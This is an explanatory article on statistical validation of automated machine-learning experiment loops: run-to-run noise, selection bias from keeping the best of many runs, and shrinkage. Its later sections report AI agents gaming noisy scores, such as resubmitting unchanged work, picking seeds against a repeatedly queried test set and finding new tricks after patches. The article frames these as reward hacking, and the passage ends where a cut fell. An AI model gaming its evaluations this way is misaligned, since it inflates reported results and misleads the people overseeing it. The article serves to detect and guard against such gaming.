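# Statistical validation of automated machine-learning experiments: repeated runs, cross-validation and robust aggregation

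## What is an automated experiment loop, and why do its scores vary?

An automated experiment loop is a program that runs machine-learning experiments without a person at every step. It proposes a change to a model or its training code, runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps or discards the change before proposing the next. Search programs that tune settings such as the learning rate have worked this way for years. More recently, developers have used AI agents to run the same cycle. These agents are language models that can edit files and run commands, so they can rewrite any part of the training code.

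The scores in such a loop are noisy. Training the same program twice usually gives slightly different results, so a loop that keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that scored better only by chance. Statistical validation is the set of methods for telling these changes from real improvements. It includes repeating runs, checking the winner on data not used in the search, averaging over several splits of the data, and reporting the median score instead of the best. How much each method helps depends on where the noise comes from.

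### One turn of the loop

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, released a compact example in March 2026 under the name autoresearch. It trains a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU) and consists of three files that matter. One holds the data preparation and the scoring code, which the agent leaves alone. The second is the training script, with the whole model and its optimiser in it, and the agent may change anything there. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes for the agent. One turn goes like this:

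1. The agent edits the training script. The edited script is a *candidate*.
2. The script trains a model for five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up. One complete training and scoring is a *run*.
3. The scoring code computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better.
4. The agent compares the score with that of the *incumbent*, the best candidate so far. If the new score is lower, the edit stays and the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the agent restores the old script.
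5. The agent logs the result and starts again.

That makes about 12 experiments an hour and roughly 100 a night, according to the blog Garry's List. In a Hacker News thread, a reader asked how this differed from ordinary tuning of settings. Karpathy answered that the agent can modify code arbitrarily and can approach a good value one trial at a time, but he acknowledged that many of its changes only tuned existing settings.

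According to Karpathy, as reported by Fortune (2026), an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training time. Applying the same changes to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's post, the gains also added up when he combined the changes. In a separate overnight session, validation bits per byte fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to the report the agent posted on Karpathy's behalf.

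nanochat's *Leaderboard* is the file where Karpathy records each faster recipe for training nanochat, his small open-source language model. It lists repeat runs of the improvements as a group, but none of any single change. The changes came from a private version of autoresearch that worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy moved them together into a 24-layer model and trained it five times with identical settings.

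### Data, seeds and spread

Machine-learning practitioners divide data into three sets. Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled photographs. The model learns from 8,000 of them, the *training set*. Another 1,000 form the *validation set*, and candidates' scores on it guide the search. A candidate that labels 912 of these correctly scores 91.2%. The last 1,000 are the *held-out test set*, which plays no part in any decision. After the search, the team scores the chosen candidate on the test set, where it might label 903 correctly, or 90.3%. Autoresearch bases its keep-or-revert decisions on validation text.

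A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so fixes the run's random choices. With seed 42, the first three weights of a network might be 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07 every time, while seed 137 would give three different weights. Neither seed is inherently better, but a commenter in simonpure's thread noticed that the last "kept improvement" in the public autoresearch chart was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. Karpathy later said that in another overnight session, seed 137 had not helped and a gain from a different setting had failed to reproduce.

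The *standard deviation* measures how widely scores scatter around their mean. *Run-to-run noise*, usually written σ, is the standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs of the same candidate. For example, before the autoresearch changes to nanochat, Karpathy ran one training command seven times and scored each model on CORE, an average over 22 language tests. The older model GPT-2 gets 0.2565 on CORE. The seven runs scored 0.25373, 0.2584, 0.25489, 0.2568, 0.25732, 0.26765 and 0.25119.

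Their mean is 0.2571. Their standard deviation is 0.0052, calculated by adding up the squared differences between each score and the mean, dividing by six (one fewer than the number of runs) and taking the square root. The *standard error* measures how much the mean would typically vary if someone repeated all seven runs. For k runs with standard deviation σ, it equals σ/√k, here 0.0052/√7, or about 0.0020. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

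The mean was above the GPT-2 threshold, as Karpathy noted, but by only 0.0006, which is less than a third of one standard error. Three of the seven runs fell below the threshold, and without the highest run the mean would be 0.2554, also below it. It is therefore unclear from these runs whether the recipe beats GPT-2 on average.

The evidence for the autoresearch bundle is much stronger. Its five runs averaged 0.2690, which is 0.0119 above the earlier mean, with a shorter training schedule that cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. If those five scores varied about as widely as the earlier seven, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.0031, so the gain is nearly four standard errors and luck is a poor explanation for it. But the result applies to the bundle as a whole, and it would look much the same if a third of the 20 changes did nothing. The loop itself judged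 changes by validation loss, which Karpathy describes as smoother and less noisy than CORE.

### Where the variation comes from

Repeating an experiment with a few different seeds, as is common, varies only some of the sources of noise.

| Source | What differs | What a new training seed does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers in the network before training | Varies them |
| Data order | The sequence in which training examples arrive | Varies it, if the seed also controls the shuffling |
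| Hardware and software | Rounding in parallel arithmetic; GPU model; library versions | Does not control the rounding; leaves the machine and the libraries as they are |
| Train/test split | Which examples teach the model and which score it | Leaves it fixed, unless the program redraws the split |
| Finite test set | Which cases happened to land in the test data | Leaves it fixed |
| Language-model sampling | The words a model draws when it answers or grades | Does not control it; the draws change anyway unless someone fixes them separately |

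Repeated runs can miss a source of variation, such as data order, if it stays the same in every run. Karpathy found that nanochat scored slightly better when he shuffled the large blocks of training text into a different order, and that the default order was among the "unlucky" ones. He had not expected this, since the documents inside the blocks were already in random order. All seven runs above used the same command and therefore the default order. Their spread came from mild nondeterminism in training, and more repeats would not have revealed that the default order was unlucky.

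Hardware noise comes from rounding. A computer that keeps four significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because 1000.4 rounds down to 1000 at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and training amplifies the tiny differences over many steps. A limit on clock time, like the five minutes in autoresearch, also adds noise, because the candidate gets fewer training steps if the machine slows down for a moment.

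If a model answers correctly with probability p and the test has m independent questions, the finite test set gives its score a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m). At 90% accuracy, that is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.3 with 10,000. Two candidates that answer the same questions share some of this random error, so the difference between their scores is usually less noisy than the formula suggests. However, the particular choice of questions skews both scores.

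Language models can make scores vary in two ways. The candidate may be a language model or an agent that samples its answers, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The loop may also use a language model as a judge, which can give the same essay 7 out of 10 and then 8 if it samples its verdicts.

### How large each source is

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) made the founding measurement of this variation for deep learning in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each task, they varied one source of randomness at a time, training 200 times while holding the others fixed. To vary the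 data, they used the bootstrap, drawing a training set at random with replacement and testing on the examples not drawn. To measure how much luck affects the search for good settings, they ran the whole search 20 times, with a budget of 200 trials each time.

The choice of data was the largest source of variance. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so half the variance still means about 71% of the spread.) The search for settings contributed on average as much as the initial weights, which matters here because an experiment loop is a search of this kind. The contributions overlap, so adding them doesn't give the total. On the three classification tasks, the spread from redrawing the data closely matched the textbook formula for a finite test set, so much of the apparent sensitivity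 to the split comes from having too few test examples.

Two details of the design limit how far the ranking generalizes. First, both language tasks started from the same pretrained network, with random initial weights only in its final layer, and the image-outlining model also had a pretrained core. In three of the five tasks, the experiments therefore measured only part of the effect that random initial weights can have. Second, the datasets were small by current standards, one of them with only about 2,500 examples. The order could well be reversed in a loop that trains from scratch and scores on a huge body of text. It is safer to conclude that varying the seed captures only part of the noise, and the smaller part when the test set is small.

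Bouthillier and colleagues also worked out what goes wrong when a source stays fixed. Runs that share one arbitrary choice, such as one split or one set of tuned settings, err in the same direction, so their scores correlate. If ρ is the average correlation between runs and σ² the variance of one run, the variance of a mean over k runs is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · σ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of runs grows. With σ = 1 point and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.61 points for ten correlated runs, compared with 0.32 for ten independent ones. With a hundred runs, it is still 0.55 points if they are correlated, compared with 0.10 if they are independent.

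The measurements supported this. When the researchers varied only the initial weights, which was common practice then and still is, a hundred runs gave an estimate no more reliable than about two fully independent runs would, even on the most favourable task. When they varied everything except the search for settings, a hundred runs were as reliable as between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 when the search was varied too. They also found that the noise was similar in size to the improvements that papers had reported on these benchmarks over the years.

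Their appendix reports that results differed between GPU models and between versions of the software library PyTorch. Some networks gave reproducible results only after the team switched on a special deterministic mode. The team never achieved exact reproduction for the image-outlining task, and measured the remaining noise by training 200 times with every seed fixed.

### When the candidate is itself an agent

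Much current work tries to improve agents, whose scores have a different kind of noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which an agent must repair code until automated tests pass. They combined three language models with two scaffolds (the surrounding program that gives a model its tools) and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 problems ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt.

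The ten repeats used the same set-up, with no training between them, but the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is a better measure of the variation than the gap between best and worst, which tends to widen with more repeats.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any combination, and in several it increased it. The abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this is true of only three of the six temperature-0 combinations; the others were between 1.0 and 1.5. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the switch also lowered performance by 11 points, from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0. The strongest model, Devstral-2, solved over 60% of the problems on one scaffold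 but was no steadier, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.7 points across its four combinations.

The cause is again rounding, but here a small difference can have a larger effect. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. One run searched a single file, applied its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory, so the difference can affect nearly all of the work.

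So for many problems, success is close to a matter of chance. With DeepSWE-preview on the richer scaffold, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds averaged 52.9% over the problems, and the chance that all five succeed averaged 15.5%. The difference, about 37 points, is the average chance that the agent succeeds on some of the five attempts and fails on others.

These figures leave out the variation that comes from the choice of problems, because all ten repeats used the same 500. When that variation is included, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for an agent that solves 63.5% of 500 problems. That is twice the 1.1 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for Devstral-2 at that score. The larger figure applies when a developer wants to predict how an agent will do on new bugs.

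Even the smaller number, a σ of 1.5 points, makes it hard for a loop to compare candidates using single runs on the same 500 problems. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a change that does nothing would beat one ordinary run of the incumbent by two points or more about one time in six. A loop that tries hundreds of changes has hundreds of chances for this to happen, and the top candidate's score will tend to overstate how good it is, which statisticians call selection bias.

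## Why does keeping the best of many single runs mislead?

Suppose the agent in an experiment loop makes only changes that have no effect, such as renaming variables or adjusting an irrelevant setting. Every candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, but the scores still vary from run to run. The loop scores the baseline and each of 100 candidates once, and keeps a candidate whenever it beats the best score so far.

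Statisticians call such a score a *record*, and symmetry gives the expected number of them. The first candidate competes with the baseline alone. Both scores come from the same distribution, so the candidate is higher with probability 1/2. The second candidate must be the highest of three scores, which has probability 1/3, and the hundredth must be the highest of 101. Adding the chances gives

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

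The loop therefore keeps about four worthless changes on average. The probability that it keeps none is about 1%, because the baseline would have to be the highest of all 101 scores. This can happen without cheating, although an agent can also exploit the noise deliberately.

The count does not depend on the shape of the noise, provided the scores are independent and come from a continuous distribution. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) explains this in its review of the theory, and its variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 records here. Plotted over time, the best score so far forms a staircase, with flat stretches and sudden jumps.

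That staircase looks like the progress chart of a working search, because people also expect real research to bring quick early gains and then diminishing returns. About two of the 4.2 expected steps come within the first ten candidates, and the flat stretches then lengthen. A record set by the 20th candidate has an even chance of still standing after the 40th. The top step is on average 2.5σ above the baseline. If σ is 1.5 percentage points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents, noise alone produces an average apparent gain of 3.8 points.

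Counting the steps can still be informative. For 700 worthless changes, the expected number of records is 6.1, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If the 20 changes from Karpathy's 700 experiments were all that his loop kept, noise alone is an unlikely explanation. But subtracting the expected 6 from 20 could overstate the number of real improvements, because each real improvement lifts the scores of the candidates built on it, and a new series of lucky records can begin at the higher level.

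### How much of the winner's gain is real

Most loops find some changes that help and some that hurt. Suppose each candidate has a *true effect*, the average gain over the baseline that endless repeat runs would show. Across candidates, these effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The loop compares n candidates, gives each k runs, and picks the highest average. Then, measured from the baseline's true level, the winner has

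expected observed gain = c(n) · √(τ² + σ²/k)

expected true gain = c(n) · τ² / √(τ² + σ²/k)

Here c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

An observed gain is a true effect plus independent noise, so the variances of the effect and the noise add. The highest of n such gains averages c(n) times their standard deviation, which gives the first formula. For the second, let b = τ²/(τ² + σ²/k), the share of the variance in observed gains that comes from true effects. With normal distributions, a candidate's expected true effect is b times its observed gain, so multiplying the first formula by b gives the second.

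If a loop tries 100 small changes with τ = 0.2σ and runs each once (n = 100, k = 1), the winner's apparent gain averages 2.51 × √1.04 σ, or about 2.56σ. Its true gain averages 2.51 × 0.04/√1.04 σ, or about 0.10σ, which is only 1/26 of the apparent gain. With perfect measurements, the loop would have found the best of the 100 candidates, whose true gain averages 0.50σ, so the noise also eliminates four-fifths of the available improvement.

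| Spread of true effects (τ) | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain | Share that is real (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51σ | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2σ | 2.56σ | 0.10σ | 4% |
| 0.5σ | 2.80σ | 0.56σ | 20% |
| σ | 3.55σ | 1.77σ | 50% |
| 2σ | 5.61σ | 4.49σ | 80% |

Single runs are therefore adequate when the changes differ by much more than the noise, but not for the small refinements that are common late in a search. Testing more candidates does not help much. At τ = 0.2σ, going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the apparent gain by 0.99σ but the true gain by only 0.04σ. Giving each of the 100 candidates 25 runs instead of one lowers the apparent gain to 0.71σ, half of which is real, but takes 25 times as much computing. This comparison does not settle whether repeats or new ideas are the better use of a fixed budget.

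*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same relation for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. The relation is a form of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. In each round of the experiments, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The noise came mainly from having few questions, so the number of questions corresponds to k. Hu and Tang used a separate set of 600 questions to estimate each true effect closely.

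They compared the predicted and actual overstatement for 72 changes that loops accepted in the first round, before any earlier decision had used the questions. With 16 questions, the accepted changes looked 9.1 points better than they were, close to the predicted 9.0. The actual and predicted overstatements were 3.2 and 3.8 points with 64 questions, and 0.1 and 1.3 with 256. The match at 16 questions was close partly because errors on different tasks cancelled out. The overstatement was 12.9 points on one task against a predicted 7.0, and 1.9 on another against a predicted 5.9, each based on only four to six changes. The formula predicts the typical size of the bias well but is unreliable for a particular winner.

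### Shrinking a score towards the average

Since only a fraction b of an observed gain is real on average, a better estimate multiplies the gain by b. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In the worked case, an observed gain of 2.56σ shrinks to 0.10σ. If proposed changes have an average effect μ other than zero, the estimate shrinks towards μ instead:

estimated true effect = μ + b · (observed gain − μ)

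When every candidate has the same number of runs, b is the same for all of them, so shrinkage changes the claimed gains but not the ranking. When the number of runs differs, the ranking can change too. Suppose τ = 0.5σ, candidate A gained 2σ in a single run, and candidate B averaged a gain of 1σ over nine runs. A's gain shrinks to 0.40σ and B's to 0.69σ, so B is probably the better choice.

Shrinkage can also show when to reject the winner. Most proposals in the Qwen loops were harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. If the average proposal lowers the score by 0.1σ and τ is 0.2σ, the shrunken estimate is positive only when a single run shows a gain above 2.5σ. A loop that accepts any measured gain would therefore accept many changes that are likely to lower the score.

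However, b depends on τ, which nobody knows in advance. A loop can estimate τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed gains, but in the worked case τ² is only 0.04σ² of a total of 1.04σ². With 100 candidates, the estimate of that total has a standard error of about 0.15σ², nearly four times τ², so a hundred single runs cannot show whether the changes differ at all.

Estimating b worked better for Hu and Tang, because their candidates differed more. Using only data that the loop had already collected, they shrank the winners' average advantage to within 0.6 points of its held-out value. With 16 questions, the unshrunk advantage was 5.0 points too high. Averaging over many rounds helped, because the estimate from a single run was imprecise. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same correction to a system in which an agent guides prompt optimisation. Its appendix describes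 the system's headline gain of 29.4%, chained together from successive winners, as optimistically biased.

### The optimizer's curse

The problem is older than machine-learning agents and can occur without normal distributions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for managers who estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the managers should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate.

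Let W be the project with the highest estimate and B the project that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, but its true value is no higher, so W's error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and noise doesn't affect which project is truly best. W's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise ever changes the winner.

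Smith and Winkler's example has three options and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the average disappointment is c(3) = 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. With the true values one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22, even though the choice is correct 73% of the time. A loop can therefore pick the right candidate and still overstate its gain.

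Their Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with what was plausible beforehand. When the distributions are normal, this gives the shrinkage formula above. Companies that run many randomised trials of product changes have the same problem. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this remedy at Meta that adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each trial.

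### What a lucky incumbent does to later experiments

In a loop, an inflated score makes the report wrong and also becomes the bar for later candidates. In the worked case, that bar is 2.46σ above the incumbent's true quality. A change that is truly 1σ better than the incumbent, five times the typical effect, would clear it in a single run about 7% of the time. If the bar were set at the incumbent's true quality, the chance would be 84%.

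Rescoring the incumbent on a fresh seed removes the selection bias from the score a challenger must beat. The better of the two candidates then wins 76% of the time. The remaining errors come from ordinary noise in the two runs, and averaging several fresh runs of the incumbent reduces them. That average should exclude the incumbent's original lucky score, which would bring back part of the bias.

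Rescoring the incumbent has a drawback, because an inflated score keeps out bad candidates as well as good ones. A change that is 0.5σ worse than the incumbent beats the inflated score about once in 650 attempts, but it beats a single fresh run 36% of the time. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) proves that rescoring can make a large difference. It analyses a simple search that flips bits in a string to maximise the number of ones before the first zero, with noise that sometimes flips bits before scoring. The search solved the problem efficiently when it kept old scores, even if noise affected a constant share of evaluations. It tolerated only very rare noise when it rescored its incumbent at every comparison, because an unlucky rescore let a worse string take over.

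Their explanation also implies that the result should hold when a search can recover from a lucky score by soon finding a candidate whose true quality matches it. This is likely when the effects of changes vary more than the noise does. In the worked case, the noise is five times the spread of the changes, so matching the lucky score could take a very long time. For such a loop, it makes more sense to rescore the incumbent over several runs and require a new candidate to win by a chosen margin, rather than by the random margin that a lucky score imposes.

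The evidence from language-model loops is less clear than the arithmetic. Hu and Tang found that changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains less than the model for fresh data predicted, which is consistent with the incumbent's score being inflated. But drawing new questions for each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three seeds. More careful acceptance rules did not help either. With 16 questions, a margin based on shrinkage ended 2.1 points below keeping the best (standard error 1.1), and a rule that confirmed each winner on half of the questions ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Both rules reused the same few questions throughout, so this is weak evidence about loops that can make fresh runs.

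The agent also builds on false gains. A harmful change can be accepted even when the loop tests it alone. If a change lowers the true score by σ and the loop knows the incumbent's quality exactly, the change is still accepted 16% of the time. In those cases, the noise in its score averages +1.53σ, so the log records an average gain of about 0.5σ for a change that lowered the true score by σ. Later candidates include the harmful change, and the agent may spend its next experiments refining the idea.

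*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing what agents wrote about their experiments with the logged results. On a task to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the best result so far in that session. The agents built a later experiment on 91% of the results they read as improvements, and on 20% of those they read as failures. As a result, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended a supposed improvement that failed this test. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since rerunning one configuration changed the loss by more than most configuration changes did. The test can wrongly reject an agent's reading, because the agent may have meant only that a result beat the version it had just edited. It can also accept a result that beat the previous best by luck.

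False wins may also explain why some agents stop improving when they get more time. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on 30 data-science competitions. When the agent chose its own data splits and reported its own scores, its average percentile among human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With one fixed split, hidden labels and outside scoring, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. *AIRA2* attributes the stagnation to lucky splits and spurious successes. But the new procedure also protected the search from faulty scoring code, so selection noise accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

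### When taking the best of many is sound

If all 100 candidates have the same number of runs and the loop must choose one, the candidate with the highest average is still the best choice under the model above, but the bias affects the estimate of how good it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for randomised experiments, where the right correction depends on whether the aim is to pick the best option or to learn its value.

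Best-of-n is legitimate when the search is part of the method and the reported score comes from fresh runs. A team could define its method as "try 100 settings, take the best, and train with it", then train the winner five times on new seeds and report the average. These are *confirmation runs*, made after the selection and not used for it. In the worked case, their average would be close to 0.10σ above the baseline, with a standard error of 0.45σ, and the apparent gain of 2.56σ would disappear. For a fair comparison, the rival method also needs a search of the same size.

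Confirming a result requires new seeds or new test data, depending on what the team will use. If the team will publish a training recipe, other people will run it with other seeds, so the team needs to test it with new seeds too. If it will deploy one particular trained model, it can keep a model that lucky initial weights may have made really better, but it needs new test data to confirm the improvement. Hu and Tang took a similar approach with instructions, scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

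Confirmation runs stop correcting for selection bias if the team also uses them to choose the winner. If ten finalists get five fresh runs each and the team reports the best of the ten averages, the bias can reach 1.54 × σ/√5, or about 0.69σ.

### Correlated scores and heavy tails

The formulas assume that each candidate's noise is independent, but candidates scored on the same questions share some of their error. This shared error does not affect which candidate wins. If it makes up half the noise variance, the best of 100 worthless candidates scores 1.77σ above their average instead of 2.51σ. The staircase is lower, but it still has about 4.2 steps if the baseline has the same shared error, because each score is still equally likely to be the highest. If the baseline was scored on different questions, the shared error does not cancel and can make every candidate look better or worse than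 the baseline.

Drift over time can increase the number of new records. If a loop limits runs by clock time and other users gradually leave the shared machine, later scores creep upwards. In the extreme case where each score equals the previous one plus a random step, 100 scores after the baseline bring about ten new records, compared with about four when scores are independent. Godrèche and colleagues note that weak correlations, which fade after a few runs, make little difference to the count in a long sequence.

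Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values more often than normal noise does. This doesn't change the number of records, but it makes the jumps between them larger. For example, if the noise follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best of 100 worthless candidates scores about 3.6σ above the average, compared with 2.5σ for normal noise with the same standard deviation. A single shrinkage factor then reduces the most extreme scores too little, because they are especially likely to be flukes.

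If the true effects have heavy tails instead, the correction depends on which tail is heavy. Where rare breakthroughs are possible, a very high score is more credible than the normal model implies. In the Qwen loops, the long tail was on the low side because a few rewrites were disastrous. These failures increased the measured spread of true effects without helping to distinguish between good candidates, and Hu and Tang found that the normal model overestimated how much of a winner's lead was real.

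## How do AI agents exploit noise in their scores?

An experiment loop can keep a lucky score by accident. An agent that reads its own scores can also exploit their variation by resubmitting the same work until it gets a high score. Both inflate the leaderboard score, but the agent that resubmits has tried nothing new, and it can adapt when someone changes the rules.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that share one incumbent, and uses the term "champion pollution" for the effect on later work of an incumbent whose score was accidentally lucky. The system accepts a gain of more than 2σ at once, but a smaller gain only if a second run on a new seed also beats the incumbent. If the incumbent's recorded score equals its true quality, a worthless change passes this test 26% of the time, compared with 50% when any gain counts.

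That figure assumes one attempt per change. An agent that could submit the same worthless change ten times would have a 95% chance of getting it accepted at least once, so a test designed to guard against accidental errors gives little protection against repeated attempts.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent is exploiting noise. The change of seed from 42 to 137 in the autoresearch chart may have been an ordinary experiment or an attempt to get a luckier score, and the score looks the same either way. Repeating a run is good scientific practice, but it becomes cherry-picking when the agent keeps only the highest score.

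### What resubmitting unchanged work is worth

If an agent submits the same work ten times and the leaderboard keeps the best score, that score will average 1.54σ above the work's true quality, assuming normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For coding agents, σ is typically 1.5 percentage points, so the inflation is 2.3 points. Even two submissions inflate the score by an average of 0.56σ.

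Testing real changes may raise an agent's best score hardly more than resubmitting the unchanged baseline does. In the previous section's worked case, the highest-scoring of 100 small changes appears 2.56σ better than the baseline, while the highest-scoring of 100 baseline resubmissions appears 2.51σ better. If the average change lowers the score by 0.1σ, the first figure falls to 2.46σ and resubmission scores higher. Resubmission also takes no ideas and can't break working code. Research has a clear advantage only when the changes' true effects vary about as much as the noise does. With τ = σ, the highest-scoring of 100 changes appears 3.55σ better than the baseline.

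The incentive could grow stronger if developers also train agents on these scores. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that the automatic checks in this kind of research are the same reward signals used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If lucky resubmissions go unnoticed, training could teach an agent to make more of them. This would be *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

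### Which submission should count?

How much an agent gains by resubmitting unchanged work depends on which score counts and whether the agent sees its scores along the way. The table gives the average gain from up to ten submissions, for an agent that knows the work's true quality and the size of the noise.

| Score that counts | Ten submissions, scores hidden until the end | Scores shown, agent may stop early |
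|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.54σ | 1.54σ |
| Latest | 0 | 1.28σ |
| Average of all | 0 | at least 0.41σ |
| First | 0 | 0 |

Counting the latest score looks safe, but an agent that sees each score can stop after a good one. It should stop when the current score is higher than what it can expect from continuing. Let v(j) be the expected gain with j submissions left, in units of σ. The last submission has no expected gain, so v(1) = 0, and working backwards gives

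v(j + 1) = φ(v(j)) + v(j) · Φ(v(j))

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the probability of a value below the given point. Applying the formula nine times gives v(10) = 1.28, so the agent gets more than four-fifths of what it would if its best score counted.

An average is harder to exploit because bad draws stay in it, but an agent can still gain by stopping while it is ahead. If it stops as soon as its average exceeds its true quality, or after ten submissions, it gains 0.41σ, and a better stopping rule could gain somewhat more. Averaging also penalizes honest agents, since weak early attempts lower their scores even if they later succeed. Counting only the first submission removes the gain completely, but then an agent can't fix even a trivial bug or use its score to improve.

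It is better to score each candidate by the mean or median of all its own runs, starting from scratch for each new candidate. The loop can detect an exact copy by comparing files, but an agent can change one irrelevant setting to make the copy count as new. The loop needs confirmation runs of the finalists to guard against such near-duplicates.

### Seed-picking in a weak-to-strong experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) reports a more elaborate way to exploit noise in scores. The researchers asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, from 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one to 1 if it did as well as it would when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after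 seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and saw the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated this.

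Picking a seed this way can produce a real gain as well as a false one. Suppose half of the variance between seeds comes from real differences between the trained models and half from the choice of test questions. The best of ten models then looks 1.54σ better than average but is only 0.77σ better on new questions. The agent has found a better model but not a better method, because the same recipe with a new seed will produce an average model again. If the chosen model is then used to train later models, rerunning only the last step with a new seed no longer shows how much luck contributed. A fair test of the method would repeat the whole chain with new seeds and score the result on questions that weren't used to make any of the choices.

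An agent can legitimately use many seeds when they are part of a method that anyone can repeat. For example, one of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, trained 16 models on different seeds and averaged their predictions after dropping the extremes.

Limiting submissions suppressed the agents' tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks again. This is partly because the expected gain from resubmitting and keeping the best score falls only from 2.51σ with 100 submissions to 1.54σ with ten. Repeated scoring can also leak the test labels, a weakness separate from noise.

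None of the researchers had predicted the tricks they saw, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets. The agents' top method worked on two of these after the researchers retuned its settings, so its success was not due only to luck on the original questions.

### Monitoring 1,601 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports how often agents did this sort of thing in a larger study. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and got a score from a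 separate evaluator. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

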